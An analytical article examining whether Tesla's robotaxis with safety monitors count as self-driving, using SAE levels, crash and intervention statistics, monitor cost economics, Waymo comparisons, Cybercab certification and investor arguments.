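SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road. At Level 3, the software does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the software also handles its own failures, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights, though it may work only in certain places or conditions. Level 5 has no such limits.

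According to SAE International's *J3016* (2018), levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect the manufacturer's intentions for the finished product. The document covers almost exactly the case Stephenson described. Under *J3016*, a test driver who sits in the car to supervise a Level 4 system during development, and intervenes when necessary, does not make it a Level 2 system. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) excludes Level 1 and 2 features. Supervising a prototype is therefore a different job from driving a Level 2 car, even if the two look the same to a passenger.

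The best version of Stephenson's claim is that Tesla designed its Austin robotaxi to run with nobody in the front seats and used monitors to catch faults during development, so the car was Level 4 from the day the service opened. This can be true even if the monitors intervened, because a prototype designed to be Level 4 is still Level 4 when its test driver takes over every hour.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that a person's role depends on what the design expects of them, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide to the standard, says more simply that if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving. A Level 2 car is still Level 2 even if its driver doesn't touch the controls for a year. By this standard, a lack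 of interventions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a car to drive itself.

Stephenson gains little by winning the argument this way, because a car's automation level doesn't indicate how well it performs. A company can build a Level 4 car that drives badly. SAE International also advises against using the term "autonomous".

### Tesla describes its cars differently in Texas and California

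If a car's level depends on what its maker intends, what Tesla tells regulators matters. In a January filing, Tesla (2026) told California's utilities regulator that all its rides in the state used a Level 2 system. It called such cars "wholly distinct from autonomous vehicles", because a human must be ready to take control at all times. By Tesla's own account, Stephenson's claim is false in the Bay Area, however rarely drivers there step in.

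The filing also described a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Tesla said it completed all its rides that day without interruption and credited the software's training. It added that drivers could have overridden the software at any time, but didn't say how often they did.

Tesla reports its robotaxi crashes in Texas to NHTSA as crashes of an automated driving system, a term that covers only Levels 3 to 5. It did this while the cars still had monitors, which fits Stephenson's view.

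Before the Austin launch, Koopman asked whether a person who had to step in remotely would be a test driver for a Level 4 prototype or the supervisor of a Level 2 feature. He thought the answer would make a big regulatory difference, and that Tesla had "tried to have it both ways" with regulators and stockholders. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he argued that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to confuse the two levels, which is dangerous because drivers who overestimate the automation may stop paying attention.

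Remote driving slightly complicates Tesla's claim to Level 4. A system that sometimes relies on a remote person to bring the car to safety after a failure is Level 3. But most of the Teslas that crashed under remote control had already stopped or couldn't proceed when the operator took over. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, accepts that these cases don't disqualify the company from Level 4.

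### What "supervised" means to customers and regulators

Shaikh reported that Black was talking about how consumers see a robotaxi when he said that one with a monitor is "by definition supervised". Black wasn't using SAE's definitions. Passengers can see an employee in the front seat, but they don't know what Tesla's engineers intend. Their view is a sensible one for an investor trying to work out whether people will choose Tesla over Waymo.

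Black also expected the next big boost to Tesla's shares to come when the company removed the monitors from its roughly 150 robotaxis, because that would signal "an imminent scale up" to investors (Jain, 2025, *Gary Black Says This Is The Next Major Catalyst For TSLA Stock*).

Texas and California law also treat removing the driver as a separate step. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has one permit for testing with a driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment. The first supports Stephenson, since it treats a car with a driver aboard as an autonomous vehicle under test. But a company needs another permit to send out a car without a driver.

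In November Tesla still couldn't offer paid driverless rides in California, though Waymo and Zoox could, according to Motorhead. Tesla therefore has to keep drivers in its Bay Area cars until the state lets it remove them, even if they never touch the wheel.

Texas requires less. A company needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it runs cars on public streets without a human driver, but to get it, the company mainly has to attest that it can operate safely, Slashdot reported. The state can withdraw the approval if a driverless car "endangers the public".

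Koopman draws the same line for safety reasons. He thinks a robotaxi service really launches when the company first removes the safety driver, because from then on any driving mistake can cause a crash.

### How often do monitors step in?

Fortune reported that the rail-crossing stop, which shows that a safety driver has intervened at least once, happened during a 42-minute ride. The passenger, Joe Tegtmeyer, otherwise called the ride "almost perfect".

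Stephenson may have meant only that interventions are very rare. That is hard to check because Tesla, unlike Waymo, doesn't publish detailed reports of disengagements (moments when a human driver takes over). ArenaEV criticized Tesla for this.

The nearest available figure comes from a community-built tracker that Black cited in November 2025. It showed that Tesla owners using version 14 of the company's Full Self-Driving software in their own cars drove nearly 4,000 miles between critical interventions, about ten times as far as with version 13. Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of the software, which may do better.

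If the illustrative car needed one critical intervention per 4,000 miles, that would be about one every 17 days. A passenger taking rides of 3.6 miles, Waymo's average in California, would see one about every 1,100 rides. Stephenson could therefore watch hundreds of rides without a critical intervention in a car that was far from ready to operate without a safety driver.

Angry Bear's *The robotaxis that aren’t* (2025) quotes an estimate that a service with safety drivers can manage with one intervention a day, while a service without them needs a system that can go more than 500,000 miles without an intervention, about a human lifetime of driving. The illustrative car drives 240 miles a day, so the second requirement is about 2,000 times as demanding. A car that goes 4,000 miles between critical interventions easily meets the first requirement but would have to improve 125-fold to meet the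 second.

A lack of interventions can also mean that the monitor failed to step in when needed. Someone who has watched a car drive well for weeks may be slow to react when it makes a mistake. Tesla's robotaxis had 19 reported crashes with monitors aboard, although a monitor couldn't have prevented all of them. In one, an Austin city bus hit a parked robotaxi, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in 14 Crashes in Eight Months*.

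### What can 380,000 clean miles prove?

Cars without monitors are a better test of autonomy because nobody in the car can correct the software's mistakes. In July, Tesla said its cars had driven their first 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported.

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how much a clean record like this can prove. Suppose incidents happen independently, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which gives:

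95% upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ miles without an incident

For 380,000 miles, the bound is one incident per 127,000 miles. Tesla's record is good evidence that its cars have notable incidents less often than that, but it can't show how much less often.

Human drivers crash less often than once per 127,000 miles on every available measure. They have a minor collision every 229,000 miles and a major one every 699,000, according to TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab*. TechSpot gives one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after adjusting for unreported crashes. Koopman puts deaths at roughly one per 100 million miles.

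The table shows how many clean miles Tesla would need to rule out a rate worse than the human rate. The last column gives the chance that average human drivers would have had none of these events in 380,000 miles.

| Event | Miles per event, human drivers | Clean miles needed | Chance of none in 380,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, including unreported ones | 200,000 | 600,000 | 15% |
| Minor collision | 229,000 | 687,000 | 19% |
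| Police-reported crash | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 47% |
| Major collision | 699,000 | 2.1 million | 58% |
| Death | about 100 million | about 300 million | over 99% |

If "notable" means a major collision, ordinary drivers would have matched Tesla's record more often than not. Even a fleet with three times the human rate of major collisions would have had about a 20% chance of matching it.

### What does "notable" leave out?

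It leaves out at least six crashes. Motorhead counted three driverless Tesla robotaxi crashes a month in federal data from May through July, so six had happened by the end of June and up to nine by the earnings call on July 22. One was the Houston crash in which a remote operator hit a tree stump at 2 mph. That month, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported four more Tesla crash filings, one of them classified as a remote-operator collision.

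If minor crashes count, Tesla's record isn't clean, with six to nine crashes in 380,000 miles, or one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles. Tesla could fairly say that hitting a stump at 2 mph isn't notable, but excluding minor crashes leaves only the human benchmark for serious crashes, and 380,000 miles is far too few to test Tesla against that.

### Crash rates with and without monitors

By the end of September 2026, the federal data showed 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The table combines these counts with estimates of miles driven. Its periods for cars with monitors overlap.

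| Cars | Period | Crashes | Miles driven | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | July to November 2025 | 9 | about 500,000 | 55,000 |
| With monitors | First eight months of service | 14 | about 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Without monitors | January to June 2026 | 6 | about 250,000 | 42,000 |
| Without monitors | July to September 2026 | 18 | about 1.75 million | 97,000 |
| Without monitors | January to September 2026 | 24 | about 2 million | 83,000 |

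Tesla's cars seem to have crashed about once every 83,000 miles without monitors, compared with once every 57,000 miles with them. This doesn't mean the monitors were useless, because Tesla presumably removed them from the cars and areas it trusted most, and its software improved over the year. With so few crashes, the difference could also be chance.

From July to September, Tesla's driverless cars had three times as many crashes as in the first half of the year but drove about seven times as far, which suggests that crashes grew more slowly than mileage. Motorhead concluded that robotaxi crashes had grown faster than mileage, pointing to three driverless crashes in July, nine in August and six in September.

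One crash per 83,000 miles is still more than twice the human rate of one per 200,000. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since 24 crashes in 2 million miles fits a true rate between one per 56,000 miles and one per 130,000. A bigger problem with the comparison is that robotaxi companies have to report events that most human drivers would never think of as crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph and a pothole hit at 5 mph.

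Even the injury labels in the federal data need careful interpretation. In September, a Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. One rider later claimed to have sought medical care, so the data lists a minor injury with hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

The Cybercab's eight crashes show why it is hard to compare cars with and without a human driver. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved test cars with steering wheels, pedals and a human supervisor. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, the driverless cars were going no faster than about 5 mph, and the two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. Loynds, however, describes an Austin crash at 5 mph that sent someone to a hospital.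 Either way, the supervised cars were doing harder driving, including a Florida trip that ended in a 53 mph crash.

Comparing serious injuries would be fairer, but Tesla has too few driverless miles for that. Motorhead's count includes one driverless crash with a hospitalization in nearly 2 million miles, which is consistent with a true rate of either one per 360,000 miles or one per 50 million.

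### How does Waymo compare?

Waymo's raw crash rate looks surprisingly similar to Tesla's. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June, and Motorhead counted about 2,700 crash reports. That is about one report per 100,000 miles, well within the range of plausible rates for Tesla.

Waymo's true rate must be lower than that, because the 2,700 reports include Zoox's and run to November, by which time Waymo had driven tens of millions more miles. Some of the cars also had test drivers. A count that gives a pothole the same weight as a broken leg is a poor measure of safety, so the similarity isn't good evidence that Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's.

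Waymo has driven over a hundred times as far as Tesla without anyone in the front seat. That is far enough to measure how often its cars seriously injure people, and Tesla is still a long way from being able to do the same.

### When does a monitor pay for itself?

A monitor is worth the money if the losses they prevent cost more than they do:

break-even distance = size of the loss prevented ÷ monitor's cost per mile

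At the illustrative cost of $1.67 a mile, a monitor is financially worth keeping if they prevent at least one $100,000 loss every 60,000 miles. If they prevent such losses less often, Tesla would save money by removing the monitor and paying for the crashes.

| How often the monitor prevents a loss | Average loss needed to justify the monitor |
|---|---|
| Every 240 miles (once a day) | $400 |
| Every 4,000 miles | $6,700 |
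| Every 60,000 miles | $100,000 |
| Every 83,000 miles | $139,000 |
| Every 500,000 miles | $833,000 |
| Every 6 million miles | $10 million |

Employing a monitor probably saves more money than it costs if the car needs a critical intervention every 4,000 miles. Many of those interventions would prevent nothing worse than a scraped bumper, but preventing a few serious injuries would be enough to bring the average saving per intervention above $6,700.

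Safety monitors look like poor value at the crash rate of Tesla's driverless cars. Even if monitors had prevented all 24 crashes, they would have been worth paying for only if the average crash cost at least $139,000. If half the crashes were unavoidable, the other half would have had to cost an average of $278,000 each. Low-speed contact with poles, dumpsters and SUVs rarely costs close to that much.

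For ordinary crashes, insurance costs also show that Tesla was right to remove the monitors. Morgan Stanley puts insurance at 30 cents a mile, so even a monitor who made it completely unnecessary would save Tesla less than a fifth of what the monitor costs.

### What Cruise lost

The most expensive crashes can cost far more than an insurer would pay. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then rolled about 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned underneath, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Later that month, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country. Cruise paid the victim roughly $10 million to settle, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

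The settlement alone would have paid for 6 million miles of monitoring at the illustrative rate. A person in the front seat probably wouldn't have prevented the first impact, but they would very likely have known that someone was under the car and kept the car still. A monitor couldn't have prevented all of Cruise's troubles, though, because California regulators also fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash.

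If Tesla drove as far in Austin every week as it did in its best October week, it would cover about 23 million miles a year, and monitors for those miles would cost $38 million. If its cars were involved in fatal crashes at the human average rate of one death per 100 million miles, the chance of at least one fatal crash in a year would be about one in five. Monitors who could prevent every fatal crash would be worth their cost if each crash would have cost Tesla more than $167 million. If they could prevent only a quarter of the crashes, the break-even cost per crash would be $667 million.

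Losing its Texas approval could plausibly cost Tesla that much, since nearly all its driverless cars were in the state and much of the case for owning its shares depends on robotaxis. The financial argument for monitors therefore depends almost entirely on rare disasters, and Tesla's 2 million driverless miles are very weak evidence of how rare those are.

Safety monitors can't protect Tesla from every regulatory risk. For instance, the outcome of NHTSA's Cybercab investigation doesn't depend on whether a monitor is in the car.

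### What is a monitor who never acts worth?

The rule of three also gives an upper limit on an idle monitor's value. If monitors have gone *n* miles without needing to act, they probably prevent no more than 3/*n* losses per mile. If each loss is $100,000, that limit falls below $1.67 a mile after 180,000 miles. Twelve illustrative cars, about as many as seem to have had monitors in Austin in mid-June, would drive that far in nine weeks. With losses of $10 million each, reaching that point would take 18 million miles.

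The longer a monitor goes without intervening, the harder the monitor's pay is to justify, so Stephenson's "never" supports Black's argument. Tesla has the intervention records that Stephenson lacks, and in June 2026 it was still paying for monitors in some of its Austin cars. Perhaps the records showed that the monitors were needed, or the cars hadn't driven far enough to rule out a disaster.

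## Is the monitor only a start-up cost?

The monitor was only a start-up cost in Austin, where Tesla paid for monitors for a little over a year and then apparently stopped. In the Bay Area, Tesla still pays for a driver in every car. Black's critics can point out that robotaxi companies generally start with staff in their cars, so the costs of a pilot are a poor guide to those of the mature business. Waymo's history supports them. But a company has to remove its monitors before it grows, because the wage bill rises with every car.

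### How long Waymo used safety drivers

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In 2015 it gave its first fully driverless ride on public roads, in Austin, in a car with no steering wheel, according to the unofficial guide *Waymo: Comprehensive Autonomous Vehicle Technology Stack*. Driverless rides took years to become routine. Waymo opened its paid service in Phoenix in 2018 with safety drivers, and driverless rides began there in 2020.

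Waymo had safety drivers in its commercial service for about two years, after nine years of development. Tesla carried its first public passengers without a monitor seven months after its service launched, and seems to have removed the last Austin monitors after about 14 months. Tesla's service was a year old when Black and Stephenson argued, and Waymo's still had safety drivers at that age.

Calling the monitors a start-up cost is a good answer to the claim that they proved Tesla's Austin service could never be profitable, but a weaker answer to Black, who compared Tesla's running costs with those of its rivals at the time. Passengers in Austin in June 2026 were choosing between Tesla and Waymo, which had long since stopped paying drivers to accompany its customers there.

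Waymo still puts drivers in its cars when it enters a city, but mostly before it has any customers. These drivers make maps that let Waymo offer a fully autonomous service "from our first trip", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In Toronto, Waymo plans to put cars on the streets well before it starts carrying riders, which it hopes to do in 2028, CleanTechnica reported.

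Drivers who work only before the service opens are a start-up cost. Suppose Waymo ran 20 cars with drivers for two years before opening in a city. The drivers would cost $5.8 million. If 300 driverless cars then worked in that city for five years, that would be about 4 cents for each mile they drove.

Tesla's Bay Area service looks less like a start-up phase, because its drivers carry paying customers and California's permit rules require them to stay in the cars. Observers have confirmed roughly 200 cars there at some points. If all of them ran 16 hours a day, their drivers would cost $43 million to $57 million a year at local pay. The actual cost is probably lower, since many of the cars may run fewer hours.

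### What monitors cost as the fleet grows

The table applies the illustrative monitor cost of $146,000 per car per year to three fleets. The last two columns use Live in the Future's estimate that a busy Tesla earns $60,525 a year after operating costs but before the cost of monitors.

| Cars | Monitors needed | Monitors' cost per year | Left after all costs, with monitors | Left without monitors |
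|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 112 | $5.8 million | −$3.4 million | $2.4 million |
| 3,500 | 9,800 | $511 million | −$299 million | $212 million |
| 100,000 | 281,000 | $14.6 billion | −$8.5 billion | $6.1 billion |

The cost of monitors for 40 cars is trivial, equal to half an hour of Tesla's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Monitors for 100,000 cars would cost about five times Tesla's operating profit for that quarter. A company that expected to keep its monitors would therefore have a strong reason to keep its fleet small.

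Hiring monitors might have slowed Tesla down before the expense of paying them did. Tesla's cars had driven about 2 million miles without a monitor by the end of September and 10 million by early December, according to 新浪汽车, the car section of the Chinese portal Sina. Between those dates they averaged nearly 900,000 miles a week, about as much as 530 of the illustrative cars would drive. To keep a monitor in each, Tesla would have needed about 1,500 monitors, and would have had to hire and train most of them within a few months.

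Black's argument is therefore better as a claim about growth than about Tesla's profits in 2026, which the monitors barely affected.

### Why was Tesla's fleet so small?

The fleet may have stayed small for reasons other than monitors. After meeting Tesla's managers in August, JPMorgan wrote that Tesla appeared to be prioritizing the Cybercab over adding more Model Ys, according to Benzinga's *JPMorgan Says Tesla Is Confident of Scaling Cybercab Operations* (2026). On this view, Tesla was waiting for a cheaper car that it had designed as a robotaxi.

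Most of the Texas registrations fit JPMorgan's explanation. The number of Cybercabs rose from 45 at the launch on September 3 to 150 on October 9. Benzinga put the whole Texas fleet at 175 at the end of August, so the number of Model Ys rose much less, from between 130 and 175 to about 200. TechRadar, citing Reuters, gave a higher total of 420 autonomous Teslas registered in the state at the launch. If those were all robotaxis, Tesla had added hundreds of Model Ys over the summer, and JPMorgan's explanation looks doubtful.

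Musk instead attributed the slow rollout to safety. On the July earnings call, he said Tesla was expanding as fast as it could "while trying to ensure that we do not harm anyone", according to a Liam Denning column quoted in the blog post *More On Robotaxis* (2026). Denning thought Musk was trying to finesse investors' discomfort with the pace.

If Musk was right, Tesla both used monitors and kept the fleet small because it didn't yet trust the software. Tesla could have afforded a thousand monitors, but they wouldn't have made the software ready any sooner. The fast growth after August doesn't settle whether safety or wages had been the obstacle, since both obstacles ended at the same time. But monitors for all 10 million of those miles would have cost only $16.7 million, so wages alone probably didn't hold Tesla back.

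### Is supervised driving a "false summit"?

Calling the monitor a start-up cost assumes that supervised driving leads to driverless service. In an August 2026 post, Waymo argued that it doesn't if a company starts with a driver-assistance system and tries to improve it into a fully autonomous one, an approach Waymo called a "false summit". Waymo thinks full autonomy requires a system built for that purpose, which then has to gain experience with nobody in the car.

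Part of the reasoning is that people "unconsciously smooth over" unusual situations. A driver might slow down early for a badly parked truck, and the engineers would never learn what the software would have done. A company could therefore collect millions of supervised miles and still be surprised when it removed the driver.

The post doesn't name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read it as a rebuke of the company, which trains its software on data from customers' cars. Those customers also make Tesla's start-up phase unusually cheap, because an owner who pays for the software and watches the road does a safety driver's job for free. Tesla had 1.7 million paying users by December, according to the Chinese business site 每经网. A billion miles of paid monitoring would cost $1.67 billion at the illustrative rate. Free monitoring is a big advantage over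 Waymo if supervised miles are worth as much as Tesla thinks, though they are worth much less if Waymo is right.

Waymo has an obvious interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) pointed out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favor Waymo, which already has a head start, and that advances in AI could still provide a faster route to self-driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried systems in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, and that they didn't meet its safety requirements. Tesla's systems of this kind may be better than the ones Waymo tried.

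Tesla doesn't seem to have answered the post directly. The closest it came was a month earlier, when Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's unsupervised miles vindicated its use of cameras without the lidar and radar that "so-called experts" recommend. *More On Robotaxis* reports that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that cameras might be enough to roughly match human drivers. But he says that with weak sensors, safety stops improving "way too early".

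Events since then have gone against the strongest version of Waymo's claim. Tesla started from a driver-assistance system and has taken the monitors out in eight cities, so it is now getting the experience without a human in the car that Waymo says nothing can replace. It is still unclear whether Tesla's safety will level off below Waymo's. Tesla's safety report says the service caused no injuries between January 22 and October 18, according to 新浪汽车, though a rider claimed to have sought medical care after the pothole crash in Dallas.

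### A car with no place for a monitor

If the software starts making a dangerous mistake, Tesla can put monitors back in the front seat of a Model Y the next day, and the back seat still holds most groups of passengers. The Cybercab has only two seats, so a monitor would leave room for one passenger. Waymo's trips in California carry an average of 1.4 people, so up to 40% of them could be for two or more, and a Cybercab with a monitor couldn't serve any of those.

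The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so the monitor couldn't drive it. With a stop button, the monitor might prevent some crashes, but somebody else would then have to move the car.

Tesla staff currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said the software to let owners do this wasn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla still planned to sell a few Cybercabs to the public that month, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software. These owners can't supervise the car for free, as other Tesla owners do, because they have no way to steer it.

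### Has the government approved the Cybercab?

No, but Tesla didn't need advance approval to put the Cybercab on the road. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and the regulator can challenge them afterward. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way. A carmaker whose vehicle doesn't meet the standards can ask for an exemption, but exemptions are capped at 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla "pointedly refused" to apply for one because it expected the rules to change, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Cybercab drove across a car park*.

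Electrek (2026) reported in April that Congress was debating the SELF DRIVE Act, which would raise the cap to 90,000. The cap won't matter to the Cybercab if Tesla's certification holds up. But if Tesla has to rely on exemptions under the present cap, it would need 40 years to reach a fleet of 100,000.

NHTSA began checking the certification on September 3, the day the Cybercab went into service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some of the safety standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. Tesla insists that they don't, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026).

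One of the disputed rules requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab doesn't have. NHTSA also asked about mirrors, turn signals and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer and got about four. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), Tesla replied by the new deadline of October 30, but the public version contains only one sentence, a notice that the whole file is confidential.

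By early December, Tesla was giving Cybercab rides in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due that month, though NHTSA had apparently not announced a decision. 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Has No Steering Wheel or Pedals*, therefore overstated the obstacle when it wrote that Tesla couldn't earn money from the Cybercab until regulators rewrote the rules, which it doesn't expect before 2028.

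A decision against Tesla would hurt the company more than the return of monitors would. In the illustrative example, the cost of a monitor makes a Model Y unprofitable, but the car can still carry paying passengers, while a Cybercab that fails certification might have to stay parked.

### Why did Black care about the monitors?

Black, an investor, mostly treated the monitors as evidence about what Tesla's shares were worth. In November 2025, he called their removal the next major catalyst and said Tesla also had to show it could drive 10,000 miles per critical disengagement. Stocktwits reported that he called this "99.999%" efficacy, although one failure in 10,000 miles is 99.99%. The community tracker he cited that month showed nearly 4,000 miles for the software in customers' cars.

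In February 2026 Black wrote that Tesla's stock could reach $500, a rise of about 17%, if the company had "hundreds" of robotaxis running without monitors in Austin and elsewhere. Shaikh (2026), in *Tesla To $500?*, explained that Black thought this would show that Tesla could expand its driverless service anywhere in the world. Yet a month later Black's price target was $325, according to Gary Black Tracker. The two numbers are compatible if $500 was his guess at how high excited investors would push the stock and $325 was what he thought the company was worth.

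Black's low target comes from his view of competition. He expects many companies to have driverless cars within five years and to compete on four things, including low cost and short waits. A company that pays a monitor has higher costs and so wins fewer customers. But removing the monitor would only bring Tesla level with rivals that had already done it, which is why he calls driverless technology "table stakes".

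He also objects to the way many bulls value the business, which is to multiply the number of cars by the trips each could make and the profit on each trip. He prefers to start with total demand for rides and estimate Tesla's share of it, and in September 2025 he said the bulls' method overstated the value three to five times, Longport reported.

In a made-up example, a million busy Teslas earning $60,525 each would make $60.5 billion a year. If the whole market needs only a million robotaxis and Tesla wins a fifth of the passengers, it would make $12.1 billion. Competition would probably lower fares too. Cutting a $10 fare to $8 would reduce the profit by another 29%.

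For the same reason, Black was unimpressed by Tesla's plans to build Cybercabs in large numbers. In January 2026 he pointed out that only 1% of car buyers choose a two-seater. Even half of that market would be about 400,000 cars a year worldwide, while Tesla was considering building 2 million, according to Stocktwits' *Fund Manager Gary Black Flags Doubts With Tesla Cybercab Design*. This is a good objection to selling Cybercabs to families, but it matters less for taxis, since by his own figures people travel 90% of their miles alone or in pairs. In March he also asked why fleet owners would buy Cybercabs when ten or more manufacturers would be offering the same kind of ride.

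### What Tesla's bulls say

The bulls expect Tesla's stock to rise long before robotaxis earn much. In June 2025, Wedbush analyst Dan Ives predicted that the robotaxi launch could take Tesla's market value to $2 trillion by the end of 2026 (Confino, 2025, *Tech bull Dan Ives predicts Tesla’s robotaxi launch will catapult the company*). Bhakdi argued that analysts won't wait for the cash to arrive because they base their targets on next year's earnings. Musk has promised a "major valuation change" once Tesla's cars can drive unsupervised.

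Morningstar made a more modest case in early 2026. It saw the first rides without employees as a sign of good progress in the software, progress that could also help Tesla sell cars and software subscriptions. It raised its estimate of Tesla's fair value to $400 a share, though it was also considering Tesla's plans for robots.

Black answered Bhakdi that analysts already forecast robotaxi earnings but assume a smaller market share for Tesla. He compared the bulls' hopes to predictions five years earlier that Tesla would sell 20 million electric cars a year by 2030. He also pointed to falling profit forecasts. On September 1, analysts expected Tesla to earn $3.14 a share in 2028, 28% less than they had expected a year before, according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Warns Tesla Risks Falling Behind in the Self-Driving Race* (2026). The forecast fell 5% in August, just as the last monitors seem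 to have left Austin. Tesla still made most of its money from selling cars, so the drop may have little to do with robotaxis, but analysts evidently didn't expect removing the monitors to add much profit by 2028.

The share price supports both sides a little. It rose 22% between August 28 and December 3, while Tesla launched the Cybercab and greatly increased its driverless miles. Black's catalyst theory predicts such a rise, though Tesla was also discussing a merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. But at $424.76, the stock was about where it had been in February and well short of $500, even though Tesla now had the hundreds of driverless cars Black had asked for. The company was worth about $1.68 trillion, so the stock had to rise another 19% in four weeks for Ives's prediction to come true.

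Bulls could also turn the commodity argument against Black. In a commodity business, the company with the lowest costs does best, and without monitors that is probably Tesla. But its profit would then depend on how much cheaper it is than its rivals. By Morgan Stanley's figures, its cost advantage over Waymo's new cars is 18 to 27 cents a mile. If competition pushed fares down to Waymo's costs, each illustrative Tesla would earn about $16,000 to $24,000 a year, and 100,000 of them would earn $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. That is around a thousandth of Tesla's market value. To justify the share price on robotaxis alone, Tesla would need either millions of cars or fares well above its rivals' costs.
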